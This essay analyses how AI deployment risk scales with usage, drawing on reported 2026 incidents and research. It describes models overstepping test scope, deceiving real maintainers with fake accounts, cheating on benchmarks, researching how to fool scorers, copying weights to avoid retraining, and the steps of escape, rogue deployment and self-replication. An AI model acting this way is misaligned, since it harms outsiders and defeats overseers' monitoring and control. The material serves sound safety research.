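A model's failure rate can vary greatly with test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, an earlier model, had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

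Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a separate group of cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 cyber evaluation transcripts in which it thought a model could have got online, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 transcripts.

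The company later found a fourth incident among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million.

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave the models little or no opportunity. Both rates are correct, but predicting what a million customers' agents will do requires knowing how many will have such an opportunity.

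Audits of cheating have the same problem. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that cheating accounted for 37.1 per cent of the passes under ordinary instructions. Of two earlier audits he cites, one found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs from a benchmark and the other in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. When he added strict warnings against cheating, the overall rate fell from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more.

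The counts are also incomplete. The British institute, UK AISI, treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

Even a perfectly measured failure rate would not show how much harm each failure does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

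### Forecasting from small tests

A company can test a model thousands of times before release, but its customers may then use it billions of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to bridge part of that gap. They started from the same at-least-one formula but let each request have its own probability of producing the bad behaviour:

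1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An ordinary test records only whether the model's answer to each request was bad. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a new answer to the same request would be bad. A request that got a harmless answer may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a bad one on another try. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they studied how the highest probability in a set of requests rises as the set grows.

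They found a fairly regular pattern. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern holds, it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, so the worst of 10,000 would have a one in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a one in ten chance. A test that produces no bad answers can therefore still give evidence that they will occur at a larger scale.

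In one experiment, researchers used up to 1,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to forecast the risk from as many as 500,000. With 1,000 test requests, the forecast chance of at least one harmful answer was off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method. The overall risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a harmful answer, because many small probabilities added up.

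A 20-fold error can matter a great deal near the bend in the curve. If a developer thinks np is 0.1 but it is really 2, the chance of catastrophe is 86 per cent rather than 9.5 per cent. When forecasting the worst single request, the method tended to err on the side of caution. Its forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

The researchers also tried the method on choices that resemble those of a dangerous model. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its weights or important information elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But Jones and colleagues point out that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match its behavior in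 more open-ended situations.

Their forecasts covered increases of at most a thousandfold, whereas going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test, which may not be true if attackers adapt or customers find new uses. The assumption is particularly doubtful for a model that can recognise a test, since it may respond differently to real requests.

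### Why none of these rates is p

The failure rate p in the at-least-one formula is the chance that an instance with dangerous goals starts a catastrophe. To do that, the instance must get an opportunity, try to use it, and succeed. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of an opportunity, a one in 100 chance of trying when it gets one, and a one in ten chance of success when it tries, p is one in a million.

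Most of the tests above create an opportunity to misbehave and then measure whether the model takes it. They provide little evidence of how often similar opportunities arise in normal use, and the act they measure is much smaller than a catastrophe. Leaving a sandbox might be the first step towards a catastrophe, but an escaped model would still have to avoid detection and gain resources.

The rates also come from models whose goals nobody knows. If a model's goals are safe, its cheating rate is not evidence of what a dangerous version would do. If its goals are dangerous, it may hold back in tests and wait until it is likely to succeed. The true p could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

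The units differ too. Gray Swan counts runs and Jones and colleagues count requests, while p covers everything an instance does over the period. An instance that handles 1,000 requests, each with a one in a billion chance of starting a catastrophe, has a failure rate of about one in a million.

Measuring p directly risks causing the catastrophe. If p were one in a million, a developer would need to run about 3 million instances to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and that failure would be the catastrophe.

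Developers therefore have to rely on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. Such a rating is hard to turn into a harm curve. If full deployment means 10 million instances and p is between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then pN is between 0.01 and 100. Deploying only a tenth of those instances would remove nine tenths of the risk at the low end of that range, but less than one part in 10,000 at the high end.

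## Harm before public release

A developer may run thousands of instances of a model before releasing it. Its engineers use the model to write code, its researchers use it to run experiments, and testers inside and outside the company test what it can do. If the model's goals are dangerous, any of these instances could do harm. So if z counts only the instances that customers run, harm can be above zero even when z is zero.

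### A test on the live internet

Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in nine runs of a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure models' hacking skills. The test involved seven models and 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The testers gave the models internet access so they could download tools. The testers also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

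Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a test network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a mistake in the instructions prohibited the intended route, which made the task almost impossible within the rules. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted approaches, failed, and looked for a way in through outside software. It submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers were not involved in the test, then used fake accounts to vouch for the code and press the project's maintainer to accept it.

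The faulty instructions explain only part of this. UK AISI found that in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the information it needed to solve the task properly.

The attack failed because an outside developer opened some of the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, who never accepted the change. The model was still pressing them when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when unusual data left a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

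Invited organisations had been using Mythos 5 since June, so its share of use outside Anthropic and the test labs was small but not zero. The maintainers would have faced the same attack even if the model had had no customers. Other incidents also began in testing, including the four that Anthropic found among its cyber evaluations and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had turned monitoring off for the evaluations that led to that attack.

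### Replaying the attack

Anthropic and UK AISI published separate investigations on 23 October 2026. Anthropic called the incident "a serious failure of alignment" and the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had not seen a model deceive real people this way in any earlier incident or internal test. It judged the overreach slightly less severe than in another Mythos 5 incident, because this time the model had tried permitted methods first.

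Anthropic also replayed the run many times without real internet access, and Bot Mutiny reports the results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays that started from early points in the run. That fell to 13 per cent when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when researchers edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers.

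*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) found the same persistence. The researchers started their replays just before the model submitted the malicious code, and edited its notes on its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. With all 16, Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still carried on in 3 out of 25.

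But when they stopped the task and asked the model directly, about four edits were enough to make most of its answers state that the attack would harm a real person. A developer who only asked the model questions would have thought it safer than it was.

Mythos 5 often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. It took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, and in some answers it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. If so, a strong drive to succeed at a test may be enough to lead a model to attack outsiders during it, even without a secret long-term plan.

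Newer Claude models did much better. In Anthropic's replays they began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
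| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |

The low figures may not mean that the newer Claude models have better goals. Those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet.

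### What a test without safeguards can show

One objection is that an incident with the safeguards off reveals little about normal operation. UK AISI cautions that the tested configurations are not commercially available and says it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic says that Fable 5, the version of the model on general release, has safeguards that would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Most customers also never give a model an almost impossible hacking task. These are good reasons not to apply the rate from this test to public use.

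But the test was itself a use of the model, and it targeted real people. If the attack had succeeded, the fact that the safeguards were off would not have reduced the damage.

Some customers also use the model without those filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the classifiers it builds into Fable 5. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that switching off such filters in a test lets evaluators measure what a model attempts when nothing intervenes. A developer needs to know that in case a filter fails.

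In the replays, Mythos 5 carried on even when its notes made clear that the maintainer was real. This is evidence against the related objection that the model thought its targets were simulated and would behave better if it knew they were real. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the test is a simulation.

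Better monitoring could lower the risk in tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying of this and similar incidents that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". But monitoring may not catch everything. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

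There is less evidence of trouble in developers' everyday work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, are several versions older than those developers use now.

### Adding up the settings

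Since failure rates differ from one kind of work to another, a developer can add up the risk setting by setting. If setting 1 has n₁ instances with failure rate p₁, setting 2 has n₂ instances with failure rate p₂, and so on, the expected number of instances that start a catastrophe is

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

This sum takes the place of np in the at-least-one formula. Some invented numbers show how the settings can compare:

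| Setting | Instances | Failure rate | Expected number that start a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chats | 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 |
| Customers' agents | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| The developer's own agents | 20,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.04 |
| Tests with safeguards off | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

Public chats outnumber internal agents 500 to 1, but the internal agents contribute 40 times as much risk. Total risk is 0.061, which gives a 5.9 per cent chance of catastrophe. Releasing the model to only a tenth of the public lowers that chance to 5.0 per cent, and releasing it to nobody lowers it to 4.9 per cent. Halving the number of internal agents while releasing the model to everyone would lower it more, to 4.0 per cent.

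Internal agents could plausibly have a much higher failure rate than public chats because of their permissions. An agent working for the developer may be able to edit the code that trains the next model, start large computing jobs, or alter the software that monitors other agents, while a chat that helps a customer write a letter can't change anything at the developer.

Developers also rely heavily on such agents. In October 2026, Infobae reported, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Neither figure covers how many instances were running or what they could change, but both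 show that a model can have a large role inside a company whatever its public share.

Even public release can cover more than one setting. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If the model has dangerous goals, so do both versions, but the versions differ in what an instance can do and who uses it. A thousand more Mythos users could therefore add more risk than a thousand more Fable users, or less if the approved organisations supervise the model closely.

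### Why a fixed harm leaves the share alone

Under minimax regret, harm that occurs before release is not a reason to release the model more cautiously, even if it makes up most of the risk. In the earlier example, a full release raised welfare by 1 if the model was safe and lowered it by 9 if it was dangerous, and the best share was a tenth. Suppose that testing and internal use of a dangerous model lower welfare by another 0.5, however widely the developer releases it. Releasing a share z of a dangerous model then gives welfare of −0.5 − 9z, while releasing nothing, the best option in that state, gives −0.5. The regret is the difference between the two, which is still 9z, so the best share is still a tenth.

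The pre-release loss of 0.5 does matter to a developer who has not yet built the model. If the model would be dangerous, not building it causes no loss, so the regret from building it and releasing a share z is 0.5 + 9z. If it would be safe, the regret is 1 − z, as before. Releasing 5 per cent minimises the larger of the two regrets, at 0.95. Never building the model has a largest regret of 1, so building it is slightly better. If the pre-release loss were above 1, not building would be better, unless internal use of a safe model brought enough benefit to offset the difference.

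A developer can therefore use the same rule to plan a 5 per cent release before training and to prefer 10 per cent once the model exists, even if nothing about the model changes in between. The preference changes because regret depends on the available options, and not building the model is no longer one of them. To keep to the original plan, the developer would have to commit to it in advance.

The cancellation is exact only if the two harms can be added together. A catastrophe that destroys everything can't happen twice, so if internal use has a 50 per cent chance of causing one, a full release adds only half as much expected harm as it otherwise would. The loss from release falls from 9 to 4.5, and the best share rises from 10 to 18 per cent. With a 5 per cent internal risk, the best share rises only to 10.5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct but would be a terrible guide to policy, since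 a developer who followed it would release more widely because its own lab was so dangerous, when reducing internal use would be a much better response.

What the developer learns from an incident also doesn't cancel out. A planner who assigns a probability to danger might raise that probability after reading about the fake accounts. A minimax-regret planner would change the share deployed only if the incident altered the best or worst case, or ruled one of them out.

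Internal harm also affects the best share to release if internal use grows with public release. More customers bring in more revenue, which can pay for more research agents, and a larger product needs more engineers and more testing. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, the internal loss rises in proportion to the share released, by 5 at full release. The regret in the dangerous state then rises from 9z to 14z, and the best share falls from 10 to 6.7 per cent.

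A wider release could instead reduce the internal loss, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips and internal agents might get fewer of them. If a full release reduced the internal loss by 5, the best share would be 20 per cent. A developer would then need to know what the chips would be doing if customers weren't using them.

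## Escape, copying and resource acquisition

A developer lowers the share deployed by switching off instances it controls. If one of those instances has already set up copies elsewhere, the copies keep running even if the developer cuts the share to zero. The harm then depends on how many copies there are, which may have little to do with how many instances the developer was running.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this danger in 2024 and called it *rogue replication*. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, a system would have to make money, acquire computers, install and maintain copies of itself on them, and adapt when security measures block it. An instance would first have to get out of its developer's control.

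### Four steps, and what would stop each

An instance can escape in two ways. It can copy its own weights to computers its developer does not control, which is called *self-exfiltration*. Or it can move only its running process (the program that holds its instructions, notes and tools) and keep sending every request to the developer's servers. The second kind of escape is much easier to end. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that if a company shuts down the server, the original and all such copies stop together. An escaped program could switch to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), but that model would have different weights and might not have the same goal.

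Strict control over access to the weights is the main obstacle to self-exfiltration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve such access as of May 2026, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Keeping agents off the internet has proved harder. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have attacked other organisations' systems. The number of authorised instances matters most before the first escape, because each one makes that escape more likely.

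The escaped instance then needs computing power, and either money to rent it or the skill to steal it. A small open-weight model runs on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, one copy costs about $1,500 a month and a thousand copies about $1.5 million. The strongest models need far more hardware. Identity checks at banks and cloud companies make renting harder, and so does a lack of business sense. In one METR test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

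To set up a copy, an agent must move the model file to a new machine with enough memory to run it, install the right software and get it working. Well-maintained servers and alert hosting companies would stop many attempts. The copies must then keep running while people look for them and shut down the machines and accounts they use.

The number of authorised instances has little direct effect on these later steps. Unless authorised instances help it, an escaped copy has to find its own computers whether the developer is running a thousand instances or a million. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists what an organisation deploying agents can do about rogue replication: cap the number of agents and their spending, and use only models that are not capable enough to replicate. All of these measures work before an escape, and after one nobody has the authority to shut down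 the whole population.

### Rogue deployments inside the company

A *rogue deployment*, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission", can also run on the developer's own computers. The weights and chips are already there and the company pays for the electricity, so such a deployment avoids much of the difficulty of the first two steps. It is also easier to stop than one outside the company, because the developer owns the machines, keeps the logs and can turn everything off.

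METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, he found a way to get enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model, and estimated that a rogue model would be caught within days or at most weeks. He also wrote 16 attack strategies that would work and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart.

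The share deployed could affect how easily a company detects a rogue deployment. A hundred unauthorised instances would add 10 per cent to the number running at a company with a thousand authorised ones, and the extra chip use would be hard to miss. At a company running a million, they would add only 0.01 per cent. A larger public release therefore makes a rogue deployment harder to detect, though good records of which job is using which chip would remove most of that difficulty.

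### When copies make copies

A *branching process* is a mathematical model of a population in which each member produces a random number of new members. Here the members are escaped copies, and the reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies each one sets up before somebody shuts it down.

If R is below 1, every escape eventually ends. The first copy sets up R others on average, those set up R² between them, and so on, so the average total is

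1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.9, each escape produces 10 copies on average, including the first. Many escapes will be smaller, and a few much larger. If each copy does the same harm and the number of escapes is proportional to the share deployed, total harm is also proportional to the share. Releasing a model to a tenth as many users would then reduce the harm to a tenth.

Lowering R can reduce the number of copies as much as cutting the number of users can. Halving R from 0.9 to 0.45 reduces the average number of copies per escape from 10 to 1.8, a cut of 82 per cent, with no change in the number of users. If R instead rose to 0.99, each escape would lead to 100 copies on average, ten times as many from the same deployment.

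When R is above 1, an escape may still fail, because the first few copies can be unlucky. Let d be the chance that the line starting from one copy dies out. It dies out only if every line started by that copy's own copies does. Suppose the number of copies each one makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Then

d = e^(−R(1 − d))

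At R = 1.5, the solution is d = 0.42, so one escape has a 0.58 chance of establishing a lasting population. With three separate escapes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.42³, or 0.93.

| R | Average copies per escape | Lasting population from 1 escape | From 3 escapes | From 5 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% | 44% | 62% |
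| 1.5 | no limit | 58% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | no limit | 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The share the developer chooses affects how many escapes occur, and therefore how likely a population is to take hold, but it has very little effect on how large the population gets. At R = 1.5, ten established populations would together reach any given size about six generations sooner than one would. Both would then be limited by how many suitable computers exist and what people do to defend them.

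The at-least-one formula applies here, with p equal to the chance that an instance escapes multiplied by the chance that its copies take hold. Suppose R is 1.5 and a dangerous model at full deployment would make five escapes on average. The chance of a lasting population is then 95 per cent at full deployment and 25 per cent at a tenth of it. If full deployment would bring 50 escapes on average, the chance is 95 per cent even at a tenth of it. If full deployment would bring only 0.05, the chance falls from 2.9 per cent at full deployment to 0.29 per cent at a tenth of it, so harm is almost exactly proportional to the share deployed.

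According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), agents persist when they set up copies faster than others take them down. This is the same as R being above 1. If a copy sets up another every 20 days and lasts for 30, R is 1.5. If hosting companies find copies twice as fast, so that each lasts 15 days, R falls to 0.75 and every line dies out, after four copies on average. Reducing the share deployed would not have that effect unless it prevented escapes altogether.

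### Where the branching process misleads

The survival figures assume that copies have similar luck. Suppose instead that one copy in ten finds a badly guarded data centre and sets up 15 others, while the rest set up none. R is still 1.5, but the chance that one escape takes hold falls from 58 per cent to about 6 per cent, and even with ten escapes, probably none would take hold. The harm curve then stays close to a straight line for longer, and a small share gives more protection than the table suggests.

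Copies of one model also share weaknesses. If investigators learn to recognise one copy, they may be able to find the rest, so losses can hit all of them at once. If R, the number of copies each copy leaves in the next generation, alternates between 3 and 0.2 as defenders fall behind and catch up, it averages 1.6. But the population still shrinks to 0.6 times its size every two generations and eventually dies out.

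Cooperation would have the opposite effect. A lone copy might be unable to earn money, find machines and watch for investigators at once, while fifty could divide the work. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) has the subtitle "Collaboration Creates a Population Threshold for Takeoff". Ecologists see a similar pattern in animals that hunt or defend themselves in groups, whose numbers fall when they are sparse and grow when they are dense. If escaped copies behaved like this, R would be below 1 for a few copies and above 1 for many, so a single escape would fail but fifty at about the same time might succeed. This would be threshold harm, and a developer who kept the number of escapes low would be much safer.

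R may also change as the copies change. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent copying its own weights file makes a perfect copy, so there is replication but no Darwinian evolution. Copies could still rewrite their instructions and tools, or replace their weights with those of a newer model. These changes might make them better at spreading, or break something and make them worse at it.

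Harm depends on more than the number of copies. Ten thousand copies that work only to pay for their own chips might do less damage than one that gets into a hospital's network.

### Tests of copying

The first tests to attract wide attention came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents built on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves. The researchers warned that AI systems might eventually "form an AI species" and collude against people.

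In their larger 2025 study, the researchers gave 32 systems ten trials each. They told each system to replicate but not how, and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Eleven of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own stronger models could complete only a few of the sub-tasks involved. In some further trials, a system working on another task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

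These trials covered only the third step. By the researchers' definition, the system copied itself to a device "which it has access to", so it did not have to break in or pay for anything. Anybody could also already download the models. The results showed that fairly small models could install a copy of themselves, which falls far short of creating an AI species.

UK AISI tested more of the steps, but one at a time. Its RepliBench, published in 2025, includes tasks such as passing an identity check at a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud provider. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access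 to the machines. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If five steps each independently had a 60 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed in about 8 per cent of attempts.

Most of these tests tell the model to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would do so without being told to, and whether they would do it to excess. Each of 21 models managed a service running on a cluster of computers, with ten trials in each of two settings. In the first, requests piled up, and the agent could start more copies of the service to restore normal response times. In the second, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting copies down. A trial counted as "overuse" if the agent started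 more copies than the task needed.

More than half of the models showed what the researchers call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The same model could look reckless in one setting and restrained in the other:

| Model | Setting | Trials with a new copy | Trials with overuse | Copies in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | Heavy load | 100% | 100% | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Heavy load | 100% | 0% | 20 |
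| Qwen-2.5-72b | Shutdowns | 80% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shutdowns | 100% | 90% | 63 |

(The 80 per cent and the zero in the third row do not fit together, unless the two columns count different things.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to replicate is a poor guide to the risk, and the first two rows support this. But operators routinely start extra copies of a busy service, and a cautious engineer might also start too many. The Claude and GPT agents used models hosted on their developers' servers, so their "copies" did not include the weights. The study is better evidence about how an unauthorised deployment might begin inside a company than about self-exfiltration.

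In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research put hacking and copying together. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a vulnerable server, install a model there with the software it needed, and get it answering requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not reach theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused:

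| Model | Released | Working copy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% |

Refusals were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82.

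The team also tested whether Qwen3.6-27B could copy itself along a chain of machines. From a single prompt, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine without human help. Each copy had exactly one target, so the experiment could show an R of at most 1, which means replacement without growth. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first target to 9 and then 6 per cent at the next two, which had different flaws.

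The targets were easy to hack because each had one simple flaw and no defences such as intrusion detection, and the researchers gave the agent each target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the experiment would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, which they did not test. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, and developers have since released several that are much better at hacking, so the success rates are probably out of date.

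Models' ability to copy themselves has grown faster than the evidence that they would try to. The Palisade team notes that UK AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt self-replication in its evaluations. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the comparison group. The harm curve concerns a model with dangerous goals, which might well behave like the model trained on those documents.

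Developers now give replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a release.

### Could R be above 1 now?

Nobody has measured R for escaped AI systems, but the Palisade results suggest what it depends on. R is roughly the number of suitable servers a copy finds per day, times its chance of taking one over, times the number of days it lasts. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of a third, a copy that lasted 10 days would push R above 1 by finding one suitable server every three days. At a 6 per cent success rate, it would need to find nearly two a day. Real servers are harder to break into than the test targets, and owners of expensive chips may quickly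 notice somebody else using them. From these figures, I would guess that R is still below 1 in the wild, but not by enough to rely on.

 Small open-weight models matter here for another reason: their weights are already public, so no company's choice of share limits them.

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR had just helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's test agents took part. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports her forecast that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She had in mind a hidden, lasting deployment inside the developer that could bring in later, more capable models and weaken the monitoring meant to catch it, while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI. She thought this could end in a takeover.

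Her forecast covers what agents will be able to do, not whether they would try. She argued, though, that another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness like the one she had just seen could give them the motive.

The strongest models need specialised hardware that few servers outside the large data centres have, which is a good reason to doubt that they could spread across the internet. Only a handful of companies hold the weights, so there are also few places to guard. Both points are weak objections to Cotra's scenario, in which the agents stay on computers that already hold the weights and were built to run them.

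A more direct reply is that rogue agents can be detected. METR's study of the four companies found that a large rogue deployment could not survive a determined search, and OpenAI did eventually notice its agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had researched ways to alter their own records in order to fool an automated scorer. Agents trying to hide from people might have gone undetected for longer.

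The investigation did not cover what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence does not rule out that they set up a lasting rogue deployment, or even copied out their weights. He doubted that they had, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". The lack of visible damage does make a reckless swarm less likely, but it is weak evidence against a deployment that is trying to stay hidden.

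OpenAI has since responded by expanding its monitoring of internal agents, tightening security and pausing internal uses of its Astra model that fell short of stricter standards, according to the Center for AI Safety. These measures should shorten any rogue deployment, which lowers R. But the researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

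METR's findings from early 2026 are compatible with Cotra's forecast, since METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". METR and Cotra differ from the sceptics mainly over whether monitoring will improve faster than the agents' ability to avoid it. If Cotra is right, a rogue deployment is most likely to start with the developer's own agents, and limiting the model's release to a tenth of the public would do little to prevent it.

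## Copies that share one goal

The at-least-one formula treats instances as independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and so the same training. If training gave one copy a dangerous goal, the others have it too. A company that runs thousands of copies often also gives them all the same standing instructions and tools.

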